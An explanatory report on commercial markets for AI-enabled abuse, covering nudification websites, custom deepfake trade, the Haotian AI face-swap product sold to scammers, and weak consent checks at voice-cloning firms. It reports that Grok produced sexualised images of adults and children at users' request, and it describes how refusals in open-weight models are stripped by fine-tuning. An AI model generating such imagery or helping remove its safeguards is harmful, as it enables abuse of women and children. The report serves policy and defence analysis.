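# Markets for AI-enabled abuse and the limits of model refusals

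## Refusals, open weights and paid intermediaries

AI-enabled abuse is the use of artificial intelligence to defraud, impersonate, sexually humiliate or otherwise harm people. Some abusers set up the tools themselves. Others pay a nudification service (a website, app or bot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude), rent software that swaps faces during a live video call, order a copy of somebody's voice, or subscribe to a chatbot that its seller advertises for crime. The companies behind the best-known AI models work hard to make them refuse such requests. How much harm that work prevents depends on what alternatives customers have, which depends on who runs a model, who can alter it and who sells access to it.

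### When a hosted model declines

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls and answers requests that users send to it. When a request fails, people tend to say that the model refused, which is often slightly imprecise. Strictly, a model refusal is a model's own trained tendency to decline a harmful request. It is one of several safeguards, which are any measures against misuse.

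The software around OpenAI's image generator screens both requests and images, so the generator itself never has to decline anything. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the request against company policy, and a request that fails never reaches the generator. A second model, the monitor, then inspects the text and any uploaded picture and can block the job. If the generator produces an image, the monitor inspects that too and can withhold it.

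OpenAI tested its image model and the surrounding safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual prompts, the safeguards around one version of the model blocked 89.1%. Another 10.4% produced a harmless image, and 0.52% produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. Across all categories, only 21.9% of prompts were blocked, because most produced something harmless. Preventing forbidden sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on blocking. These are the company's own figures for a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent ordinary traffic. They also do not measure how often a user would succeed after dozens of attempts.

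An AI company can filter individual requests and also ban the account of the person making them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes both measures for its chatbot, Claude. The company trains Claude to decline to help with harmful illegal activity. Classifiers, models each built to detect one kind of violation, run during conversations and can trigger extra instructions that steer the answer. In severe cases the company closes the account. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures don't show how many people abused Claude, because the company also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and one person can open many accounts.

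Identity checks partly address that last problem, because a banned user can get a new email address more easily than a new passport. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, but the company is introducing the check for only a few uses.

The remaining safeguard comes before training, when a developer can remove harmful material from the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of image generators trained on pictures of nudity, which lend themselves to making fake intimate images. A model trained on few nude images should be worse at producing them, regardless of who is using it.

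### What a developer gives up on release

All of these measures except data removal depend on requests arriving at the developer's machines. Staff can spot a pattern of misuse and repair a filter for every user at once. They can also switch the service off.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model without the developer's supervision, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Download sites can delete the copies they host, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant barrier to many casual abusers, but a motivated abuser can find the weights elsewhere.

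Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, review the controls that developers rely on when they host their own models, such as identity checks and limits on inputs and outputs. They conclude that these controls depend on controlling the interface between user and model, which developers give up when they release the weights. Several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so this conclusion goes against their employer's interest and deserves some extra weight.

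| Safeguard | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The developer can retrain the model and replace it for everyone | Present at first, but a skilled user can train it away |
| Input and output filters | Run on every request | Run only if the person with the copy leaves them on |
| Account bans | Cut off a known abuser | There is no account to ban |
| Identity checks | The developer can demand them | Only a download site or a firm hosting the copy can demand them |
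| Removal of training data | Works from the start | Still works, and is harder to undo than a refusal |

Refusals can be removed by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of new examples until its behaviour changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which other people can load alongside the same model. Hawkins (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that LoRA lets people make deepfake models on consumer-grade computers.

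The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model. But Tse and colleagues observe that one person's modified copy can reach a large number of users. They add that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. These requirements are less of a barrier with image models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

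The skill barrier therefore stops individuals only until someone sells them the skill. These sellers are intermediaries between the AI model and the abuser, and they do the technical work once for many customers.

### From the model's developer to the customer

Several parties, most of them running ordinary businesses, usually stand between the company that trains an image model and the man who buys a fake nude. The developer publishes the model's weights. A model library, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people upload and download models, stores them. A modifier fine-tunes the model for a purpose the library's rules forbid and uploads the result, often just an adapter. A service operator puts a modified model behind a web page with an upload button. Promoters bring in customers; they include advertising platforms, search engines, app stores and people who earn a commission on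 referrals. A payment firm moves the money. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the same trade in more detail, listing eleven kinds of technology, from training datasets to the sites that distribute the finished pictures.

The middle of this chain is large and fairly commercial. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight libraries and found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertise something that the libraries' own policies prohibit or restrict. That total counts each version and each copy on another library separately, and most of the models make sexual images of no specific person or reproduce protected characters. Only 935 fell into the category for real people's likenesses. A year earlier, Hawkins counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake model variants on two libraries, 96% of them aimed at women. The two counts are not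 directly comparable, because the studies used different definitions and search methods, and Civitai had banned models of real people by the time Wang and colleagues finished collecting data.

Some modifiers take paid commissions. Wang and colleagues traced one network of 668 models, most of them pornographic or based on fictional characters, to a shared order form that individually priced 649 characters and art styles, and to a document showing 914 completed commissions. Other modifiers give away a light version and charge for the full one. The same study found two companies renting out 3,930 of the models as hosted services, so customers don't have to run the models themselves. The companies do not publish usage figures, so the number of users is unknown.

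*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports over 200 dedicated nudification services and describes them as built on open-source models. Ding and colleagues point out, however, that the services do not disclose which model they use and that, to their knowledge, no study has yet traced the services to specific models. Most of the services likely use open-weight models. If some operators quietly pass their customers' photographs to a mainstream hosted model, that model's safeguards affect more of this market than they appear to.

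### One customer, three routes

Peter, a hypothetical customer, has a holiday photograph of a colleague and wants a fake nude of her, but he cannot program.

A would-be abuser might start with the chatbot already on his phone. He uploads a photograph, types his request and gets a refusal. If he rephrases the request, he will probably be refused again, and if he keeps trying, he may lose his account. The developer can stop him without anyone else's help and has a record of what he tried. But this works only if the developer wants to stop him. Ding and colleagues report that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children at users' request in late December 2025.

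His second option is to run an open-weight model at home. Plenty of people do this. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, identifies two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Wan, as the main ones used there. Peter would have to find a suitable model, own or rent a powerful enough computer and get unfamiliar software to work, and he may well give up. If he doesn't, no company can stop him from making the picture. The developer could have intervened only before release, when it chose the training data and decided whether to publish the model. The library can still delete the model or adapter he is looking for, which may be enough to stop a beginner. Once the file is on his computer, the only remaining recourse is legal action, which generally comes after the harm.

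A user whom a chatbot has refused can also pay a website. He uploads the photograph, enters his card details and has the image within minutes, because the operator has chosen or altered the model so that it does not refuse. The chatbot's developer has no part in this and will not learn of it. The operator could stop him but profits from the sale. This route takes the least effort from the customer, but it also involves the most outside firms. The operator needs a company to host the site, a way for customers to find it and a way to take payment, and any of those suppliers could withdraw.

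### Crime sold as a service

Markets for abuse did not begin with AI. Criminologists and computer scientists have long described cybercrime as a service industry, in which offenders buy the parts of a crime from specialists. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) uses the example of a spammer, who once had to find mailing lists, send the emails, build the shop, take the payments and answer the customers, but can now hire someone for each job. This description can be overstated. *Entanglement* (2022) cites two long-run studies of underground markets that found clear specialisation but few listings for crime "as a service". One possible reason is that much of the work requires technical skill but not secrecy, so criminals can hire for it openly. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026) argues that programming is a fairly marginal skill in these businesses, and that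 their success depends more on logistics, administration and business sense. Where the trade matures, it produces commoditised misuse, which is abuse sold as a standard product at a posted price. Buyers need no skill to use it and can get it from any of several interchangeable sellers.

The remaining questions are what refusals prevent and what affects the sellers. If the chatbot turns Peter away on Monday and he pays a website on Tuesday, the refusal has delayed the abuse of his colleague by a day. If he loses interest, or loses his nerve because he would have to pay and leave a trace on his bank statement, the refusal has prevented it. There are certainly men of both kinds, and the value of a refusal depends on how many there are of each. A refusal by a mainstream model does not affect the sellers unless they secretly depend on that model, but losing a host or a payment account might.

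## When abuse becomes a commodity: nudification services

How quickly Peter can replace the chatbot that refused him depends on how the sellers operate. He has several chances to give up if he must find a skilled stranger, agree on a price and wait for the result, but almost none if ordering a fake nude is as easy as any other online purchase. Misuse is commoditised when the product is standard, the price is posted, the buyer needs no skill, and switching between sellers is easy. Nudification services clearly meet the first three criteria. They mostly meet the fourth, although there are fewer independent sellers than there seem to be.

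### Ordering from a menu

For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular nudification websites in July 2024 and recorded what each offered and charged. They thought it unethical to upload anyone's photograph, so they could describe what the sites advertised but not how well the software worked.

Eighteen of the sites sold the same basic product, a fake nude of the person in an uploaded photograph. Nine sites could also place the person in a sexual scene. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports in *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users via Apple, Google, Meta* that a growing number of services have since begun to offer short explicit videos made from a single photograph.

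Prices are public and very low. At the cheapest paid tier, the 19 automated sites charged an average of $0.31 per image, ranging from six cents to a dollar. On the remaining site, a human "expert" used AI tools to make the images, which cost at least $20 each. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports similar prices two years later, with images at 10 to 50 cents each and monthly subscriptions at $9.99 to $19.99.

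Most services let people start for free, typically with one to five images. Eight of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined offered a free nude, but all eight blurred it or put a large watermark on it, so the customer had to pay to see it properly. A customer who has uploaded a photograph and seen a blurred result is much closer to paying than someone who has just read a chatbot's refusal.

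Customers need no skill beyond choosing a file. Ten of the 20 sites required an account only when visitors tried to generate or buy something, and four let visitors generate an image without one.

Switching between sellers looks equally easy, since so many sites offer nearly the same thing at nearly the same price. Traffic figures provide some evidence that customers do switch. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that one leading service's main web address received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Total visits to ten of the top sites rose by only 4% over six months. Customers moving between sellers could produce this pattern, but so could the service moving its own visitors from one address to another.

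Buyers can't easily tell a working service from a fraud, however. Some of the advertisements described in Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) seem to lead to services that never deliver the promised nudes, probably because scammers have joined the trade. Buyers who pay for a fake nude of a colleague and receive nothing are unlikely to complain to their bank. The risk of being cheated is one of the few sources of friction left in this market. Friction here means the time, money, skill or risk that makes an act harder but not impossible.

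### How custom work differs

MrDeepFakes, the largest open forum for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025, hosted an older form of this trade, in which buyers commissioned videos from sellers. In late 2023, Han, Li and colleagues collected the forum's public posts, including 830 requests for paid work, for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024). Buyers posted descriptions of the videos they wanted, and sellers usually replied within a day. Most of the negotiation then moved to private messages.

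Because of this haggling, only 58 posts contained a usable price, and the average was $87.50. The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video. The highest figure, $1,500, was a moderator's guess at what a film-effects professional would charge for a scene he thought AI could not produce. Buyers offered more for difficult camera angles, for several people in one video, and for male targets, because collections of men's faces were harder to find.

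These commissions pass only the test of skill, since the buyer could leave the technical work to the seller. Each order and each price was different. Sellers weren't interchangeable either. They advertised with their past videos, buyers asked to see portfolios, and the forum gave a badge to creators who showed they made their own material. One seller had answered 531 requests. More than 90% of buyers had posted only one, possibly because they then dealt privately with a seller they liked.

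Turning this work into a product made it far cheaper and faster. One satisfied buyer on MrDeepFakes wrote that his video had arrived within a week. A nudification website takes minutes. The price of a still image fell by more than 98%, from $20 for a human-assisted one to $0.31. Starting from $87.50 would exaggerate the drop, because that was the price of a custom video.

Automation also removed the person who could refuse a request. MrDeepFakes banned requests for people who were not celebrities, and a moderator told one buyer that some creators would want proof of consent. This protection was weak, since Han and colleagues found two requests for women the buyers knew personally, one of them described as the buyer's partner, and verified sellers answered both. But somebody still had to read each request and decide whether to take the money, which nobody needs to do on an automated site.

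The most important change is that more people can become victims. The tools that MrDeepFakes sellers used worked best with many pictures of the target's face, which made people with a lot of footage online easier targets. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the forum's videos, 95.3% were women, and more than half were actors. A nudification service needs only one photograph, so its users can also target colleagues or classmates.

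Custom work is still sold alongside nudification services. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines "bounties" on the model library Civitai, where users offer a reward to whoever fulfils a request. The deepfake bounties targeted 289 women, 31 men and one non-binary person, though only 24 of the bounties openly asked for sexual material. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a mainstream site for hiring freelancers. Of these listings, 82.8% offered features that enable deepfakes, and about three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Han and colleagues had already described a market with two tiers, quick "cheapfakes" and expensive custom videos that their makers called art. Nudification services mostly serve people who would never have paid for the custom videos.

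### Forty million visitors

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for websites that turn a photograph of a real person into sexual imagery and found 181. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest had over 9 million.

This is the best available count of the sites, but it is a poor guide to how many people use them for abuse. The visitor numbers come from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic from samples, and it had no data for 21 of the sites. Someone who tried three sites probably counts as three visitors, and many visitors presumably left without making an image. The list also includes face-swapping tools and image editors that people use for other purposes but that lack safeguards against nudification.

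The last of these problems may be large. The institute's ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The institute most likely counted busy general-purpose tools that Indicator left out. Some of the difference could be growth, since a scandal over sexualised images from Grok drew attention to the subject in January, but a fivefold increase within a few months is hard to believe.

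The trade was already big in 2023, when Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in a single month. In *A Revealing Picture*, the company called the trade a "fully-fledged online industry". The two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate because the lists of sites are too different.

Just over half of the visits to the institute's top ten sites were direct, meaning that people typed the address, used a bookmark or otherwise arrived without a link that SimilarWeb could identify. Unpaid search results accounted for 25%, links on other websites for 16%, social media for 3.6% and display advertising for 2.7%. YouTube sent 1.82 million visits and X sent 1.3 million. These percentages probably understate how much traffic advertising brings the sellers, because a customer who first sees a service in an advertisement and then returns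 five times by typing its address counts as one visit from advertising and five direct visits.

A chatbot's refusal to list nudification apps may matter little at this stage, because anybody can find such apps in seconds with a search engine. The institute asked six chatbots for a list, and all six declined. It then typed similar words into Google, Bing and Yahoo, and each returned links to nudification apps on its first page of results.

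### Promoters and operators

Much of the promotion comes from affiliates, who earn a commission on the customers they bring in. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied ran an affiliate programme, and the six that published their rates paid 25% to 50% of the revenue from referred customers. One service claims to have paid its affiliates more than $2.6 million. Patane (2026), in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for Graphika, could not verify this, and a service trying to recruit affiliates has a reason to exaggerate.

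Commissions help explain why the advertising is so persistent. Affiliates do the tedious work of opening accounts and replacing the ones they lose, and the operator pays only when someone buys. Patane followed a network of about 45,000 X accounts, most of them very likely automated, that promoted a single service with more than 74,000 posts in eleven months. That is fewer than two posts per account, so losing any one account barely affects the advertising. The posts Patane checked got little or no response from other users.

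Sellers have also changed how they advertise. Patane found four separate networks of Facebook pages advertising these services. The advertisers promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos and showed women behind black boxes or emojis, but rarely mentioned undressing anyone. Their links led through harmless-looking web addresses. One network advertised four different services, which suggests that its owners sell advertising to anyone in the trade, much as specialists do in older kinds of cybercrime.

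Other promoters targeted search results. They placed advertising documents on dozens of university and government websites, including those of Harvard Business School and several US state agencies, because search engines treat such sites as reliable. They also used an AI platform, Blackbox.ai, to write articles designed to rank well on Google, and Patane found 54 of these conversations publicly accessible. Most promoted AI companions or other adult services, but 22 promoted the same nudification service as the network on X. Others offered discount codes. It is unclear how many customers these methods bring in, but sellers clearly have many other ways to reach the public when a platform closes one.

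The sites outnumber the businesses that run them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue manually checked 28 of the busier sites for shared features such as icons, support addresses and servers. Based on icons alone, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses that each seemed to have a common operator. Some operators use several sites to reach customers of different sexual orientations or languages, and a spare address is useful if the main one goes down. One of the busiest services had company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service named Estonian law.

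Some apparently independent sites also depend on each other's technology. Five of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues let other businesses send photographs to their model and resell the results, at prices from $20 to $299 for access. A new seller can therefore start without training or running a model. Customers can still switch sites easily, but some will end up with the same operator or the same model under a different name. Nobody has established how many independent operators there are.

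### What the trade earns

Operators don't publish their revenue, so researchers have to estimate it. They multiply the number of visits by the share that end in a purchase (the conversion rate) and by the average amount a customer spends. Traffic companies estimate the visits, and the sites post their prices. The conversion rate is the weakest part of the estimate because only the seller knows it.

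In 2025 Lakatos, working with Indicator, reviewed 85 nudification websites and estimated that the web trade brings in up to $36 million a year. They believe this is the first estimate of the trade's revenue. As a hypothetical example of how such a figure can arise, if the sites receive 10 million visits a month, 2% of visits end in a purchase, and the average purchase is $15, the sites earn $3 million a month, or $36 million a year. Revenue changes in proportion to the share of visits that end in a purchase, so halving that share would halve the total.

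| Conversion rate | Purchases per month | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | $18 million |
| 2% | 200,000 | $36 million |
| 4% | 400,000 | $72 million |

Indicator's own estimate also changes in proportion to the rate it used, whatever that was. With the same visits and prices, half the rate would give at most $18 million and double the rate at most $72 million. The lower figure deserves more weight because $36 million is already the top of Indicator's estimate. None of these sums is profit, because operators must pay affiliates, hosts and payment firms.

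The service says it pays affiliates up to 40% of what their customers spend, and that it has paid out $2.6 million. If so, those customers spent at least $6.5 million, over an unknown number of years. This makes a total in the tens of millions of dollars for the whole trade plausible, though the calculation relies on the seller's own figures.

This is a small business by internet standards, but it can do a great deal of harm because each image costs so little. At 31 cents apiece, $36 million would buy about 116 million images. The real number could be much lower, since people leave credits unused and pay extra for videos, but revenue is a bad guide to the number of victims.

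### Why app downloads mislead

Much larger numbers come from the app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the group put their total downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million. The group then tested the apps that the stores return for searches such as "undress" and "face swap". Its *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* gives 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue for the apps it identified this way. The group chose the apps differently each time, so the lower download total does not indicate a decline.

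Neither total measures abuse, because many of these apps are ordinary photo editors, face-swappers and video generators that can also undress women in photos. The downloads include people who installed an app for innocent purposes, some perhaps before it could undress anyone, and the revenue includes their subscriptions. The group tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist, which can show what an app is able to do but not how often customers use it that way.

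The share of downloads that led to a fake nude is unknown, but even if it were only one in a hundred, 483 million downloads would mean that almost five million people or devices had produced at least one.

One app that produced a topless image in the tests relied on a mainstream model, Grok. The app's developer confirmed this, but said he had not known Grok could make such pictures and had since tightened the app's moderation. At least in this case, a safeguard applied by Grok's developer could have stopped the app's customers as well as people using Grok directly.

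### Buyers and victims

Much less is known about the customers than about the sites, and the best evidence comes from public posts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 109,972 posts about nudification from more than 30 platforms. Of the posts it gathered from one 4chan board, 43% were outright requests to nudify somebody. Some users wanted sexual images of women they knew, including sisters and cousins. In the wider collection, 45 posts mentioned "my girlfriend" and 30 mentioned "my ex".

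Others wanted to hurt someone. One man asked for pictures of a teacher to put her job at risk, and another wanted to leak a fake nude into a woman's group chat while he thought she was unstable. The people who fulfil such requests on 4chan often do it for free, and some seem satisfied with the admiration of grateful users, who call them "wizards".

These posts probably make humiliation look more common among paying customers than it is. People who post on a public forum want an audience, while someone who buys an image and keeps it to himself leaves no trace for researchers to find. The sites' marketing, which offers to undress "any woman" and "ex-girlfriends", suggests that both types of customer exist. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined, 19 specialised in images of women. Only half of the sites mentioned the consent of the person in the photograph, and three of those did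 so only in their terms of service.

Han and colleagues cite earlier research showing that sexual deepfakes cause psychological trauma, damage to reputation and financial loss regardless of how realistic they are. A crude 31-cent image can do as much damage as an expensive video, particularly in a school or office where everybody knows the woman in it. Gibson and colleagues add that a creator may use the image for extortion, and that employers may turn down women whose names bring up fake nudes in a search. Victims also have little control over the original photograph. Of the 17 sites where users could open an account, only one let them delete it.

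Many victims are children. Lakatos cites a Save the Children survey in which one in five young people in Spain said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. The Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* gives a lower figure for the United States, where 6% of 13- to 17-year-olds, or one or two in a class of 25, told the child-safety organisation Thorn that they had been targets. It also cites a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries. The two surveys covered different countries and age groups, which may explain part of the gap between 6% and 20%. Neither can show how many of the images came from a paid service, a chatbot or a model on somebody's own computer.

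Some customers are probably children too. Of the 163 sites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from the United Kingdom, two checked users' ages, 61 had visitors click a button saying they were adults, and 100 did neither. In the app stores, the Tech Transparency Project found 31 apps with nudification features that were rated suitable for minors.

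## Cloned voices and swapped faces sold to fraudsters

The AI services sold to fraudsters provide only part of a crime, and the buyer has to supply or purchase the rest. Unlike someone who buys a fake nude, who has what he wants as soon as the image arrives, a fraudster who buys a cloned voice still has to find a victim, deceive her and move her money somewhere she can't get it back before he earns anything.

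### Where each tool fits

In *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Tom Robinson explains that a scammer needs people to target, a way to contact and deceive them, and a way to receive and launder their money. Cloned voices and swapped faces help scammers deceive people, and fake images and videos that pass identity checks help them receive and launder the money.

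A voice clone is an artificial copy of a person's voice, made from a short recording. It is most useful in quick scams, when the caller asks for money. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes such calls reported to Brookman's employer, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. One person went to the bank for $5,000 after hearing a frightened "grandson", and did not believe the teller who said it was a scam. Another fell for a fake nephew despite more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence. These stories don't prove that software made the voices, since scammers were imitating people's grandchildren before voice cloning existed. Companies are targets too. The managing director of a British energy firm wired $240,000 to Hungary because he thought his boss was on the phone.

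Live face replacement suits slower frauds. In a romance scam, the victim exchanges messages for weeks with somebody who does not exist, and will probably ask for a video call at some point. *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here*, an article from the technology news site 404 Media, describes footage of a young man flattering an elderly woman over Skype while software on his laptop gives him the face of a much older man. A scammer can use the same software to pose as a police officer or a company director.

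Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often ask new customers for an identity document and a selfie or short video. A criminal who passes this check under a false identity gets an account that can receive victims' money. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, has a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection. The companies say that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts, but they do not say how often.

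### How criminals trade with strangers

Guarantee marketplaces, which mostly run on the messaging app Telegram, handle deals between scammers and the strangers who sell them illegal software. They hold buyers' money and sellers' deposits so that neither side has to trust the other, since neither can sue if the other fails to deliver or pay.

*Evolution of Chinese-Language Guarantee Telegram Marketplaces*, by the cyber threat research company Recorded Future, describes how deals work at Dabai Guarantee, one of the newer markets. A seller first pays the marketplace a deposit. Staff then open a numbered Telegram group for the seller and display the size of the deposit next to the number. When a customer joins the group and agrees to a deal, the marketplace holds the payment until the work is done, then releases it. Staff arbitrate any disputes. The guarantee covers only deals that staff have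 registered, so private deals between the two sides are not protected.

The deposit can compensate a cheated customer, according to Robinson, but it is often small. Most of the Dabai groups that Recorded Future lists had deposits of about $500, and the largest was $2,888. A dishonest seller could make more than that from a single large order, so the marketplace protects buyers on large orders mainly by holding their payment. Sellers' concern for their reputation also helps protect buyers. Jacqueline Burns Koven of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told a US Senate committee that sellers cultivate good ratings and reviews much as they would on a lawful shopping site (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026).

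Customers still have to trust the marketplace's operators, who could disappear with everybody's deposits. Recorded Future considers this a real possibility and thinks it could damage confidence in the other marketplaces too.

Payments are almost always in USDT, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a constant value) worth about one US dollar. The money doesn't lose value while the marketplace holds it, and people can send it across borders without a bank. But each transfer appears on a public ledger, so investigators can follow the money if they can work out who owns the accounts. This is why more is known about these marketplaces' turnover than about the earnings of nudification websites.

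### Haotian AI

The best-documented AI product in this trade is Haotian AI, a program that replaces the user's face during a live video call. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, an early account from a blog about financial crime, found it on sale through Huione Guarantee for $1,200 to $9,900. In one advertisement, the seller asked how such a beautiful girl could lie. *Wired* magazine investigated the company in December 2025 and asked Telegram about it. Haotian AI's official channel then disappeared, but sales continued.

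Reporters then bought the software for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* (May 2026), an investigation that also appeared in translation as Chongluadao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026). Buying it took much longer than ordering a fake nude. After weeks of messages, a representative asked for screenshots proving that the customer owned a powerful gaming computer, then opened a private Telegram group with a technician.

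The reporters did not want to give criminals access to their own computers, so a researcher at the security company GetReal Security volunteered one. The technician took control of it remotely, switched off several security features and had the software running within minutes. The software cost $1,998 a year, plus $498 for each custom face. One reporter sent nine selfies, and support staff finished a model of his face the same day.

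The first test went badly. The software stretched the reporter's face over that of a man with a different build, who was sitting in a dim hotel room. It worked much better on a second man whose face was a closer match, even though he was using public Wi-Fi in a coffee shop. The reporter saw a man with his own face raise an eyebrow and wave at him. The picture still warped when the second man spread his fingers in front of his face, which gives potential victims one way to test a suspicious caller.

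Automated detection may be less reliable. In a 2025 study, a well-known deepfake detector was about 89% accurate on ordinary samples but classified almost all of Haotian AI's samples as genuine. Other detectors may do better.

Much of the evidence about customers points to organised scam operations in Southeast Asia. Haotian AI offers to install the software in person in parts of Cambodia, and its cryptocurrency accounts trade heavily with laundering services and other suppliers to scammers. While explaining how to use the program with WhatsApp, support staff sent the reporter a picture of a video call bearing the logo of the Washington, DC police. The department had received no reports of deepfake scams, but in November 2025 it had warned the public about people impersonating officers on video calls.

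Haotian AI seems to have built very little of the underlying technology itself. Tom Cross, the GetReal researcher, examined the program's files and found several popular AI components, including inswapper, a face-swapping model that anyone can download. Its developer, InsightFace, told 404 Media that the free version is only for research and academic use and that it can't control what anonymous people do with released code. A face-swapping model doesn't process written requests, so it has no way to refuse them, and the safeguards on mainstream chatbots don't stop this product.

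Customers mainly pay for help, since a technically skilled fraudster could build something similar for free. Like a nudification website, Haotian AI is an intermediary, but it needed at least one technician and several support workers for a sale of about $2,500, while a nudification website needs no staff to serve each customer.

Chainalysis traced more than $4 million to Haotian AI's accounts between October 2023 and the spring of 2026, or roughly $1.5 million a year. That would pay for about 2,000 one-year licences at the price the reporters paid, excluding custom faces. The number of customers could be quite different, because prices have varied and the company may have accounts that Chainalysis has not found. Several scammers can also share one licence by taking turns at the same computer.

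### Billions in turnover, mostly from other services

Haotian AI is tiny compared with the marketplaces. Robinson puts Huione Guarantee's transactions at $31 billion or more between its launch in 2021 and its closure in 2025. Tudou Guarantee handled another $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026, though Recorded Future puts the figure at $12 billion. Xinbi Guarantee has handled $21 billion and now processes about $35 million a day. At that pace, it processes more in three hours than Haotian AI earned in over two years.

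These billions are a poor measure of AI-enabled crime. Burns Koven says that guarantee marketplaces serve mainly as advertising space and escrow for money launderers. Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Laundering also adds more to turnover than other services do, because somebody who launders $1 million for a fee probably adds the whole million to a marketplace's total, while a software company adds only the price of its software.

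Other sellers offer stolen personal data, SIM cards, social media accounts and fake investment websites. Some sell tasers and electrified shackles, which scam compounds use to control trafficked workers. None of the totals has a separate figure for AI. If Haotian AI is typical of the AI sellers, their combined share of the money is probably very small.

The tools can be important to fraud even if they make up a small share of the marketplace's turnover. If $2,500 face-swapping software helps a gang take $200,000 from one victim, laundering the proceeds will add far more to that turnover than the software sale.

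### Voice cloning from ordinary companies

Fraudsters can clone a voice without a criminal marketplace, because lawful companies sell voice cloning to podcasters, film dubbers and audiobook narrators. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, a political consultant and a magician used one of these companies, ElevenLabs, to imitate President Joe Biden's voice in automated calls telling people not to vote.

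In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reported a test of six products. Researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each one, using publicly available audio. Four of the companies accepted the user's claim to have permission.

| Company | Proof of consent in the 2025 test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Researchers easily made a clone |
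| Resemble AI | A live recording | Researchers easily got around the check |
| Descript | A recording of a specific consent statement | The check was somewhat effective |

The results for Resemble AI and Descript come from NBC Miami. Brookman was more generous in his testimony and credited both companies with making misuse harder. By either account, only one of the six companies had a check that was hard for a determined fraudster to get around.

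Requiring users to tick a box will stop hardly anyone who already plans to commit fraud. It may deter people who hadn't realised that cloning someone's voice could be illegal, and it gives the company something to cite in court.

Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also asked customers only for a name, an email address or both. Consumer Reports recommends collecting credit card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. It also wants companies to block phrases common in scams. This would be similar to a chatbot's refusal, and it would work even if the user had permission to clone the voice.

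Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the test covered a small sample, relied partly on companies' own information and did not get answers from all of them. The test is also well over a year old, and a company can easily change its sign-up process. But in March 2025, a fraudster whom Descript had turned away could have gone to any of four competitors that accepted a ticked box and had a clone the same day, so Descript's strict check would have prevented very little.

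### What the loss figures count

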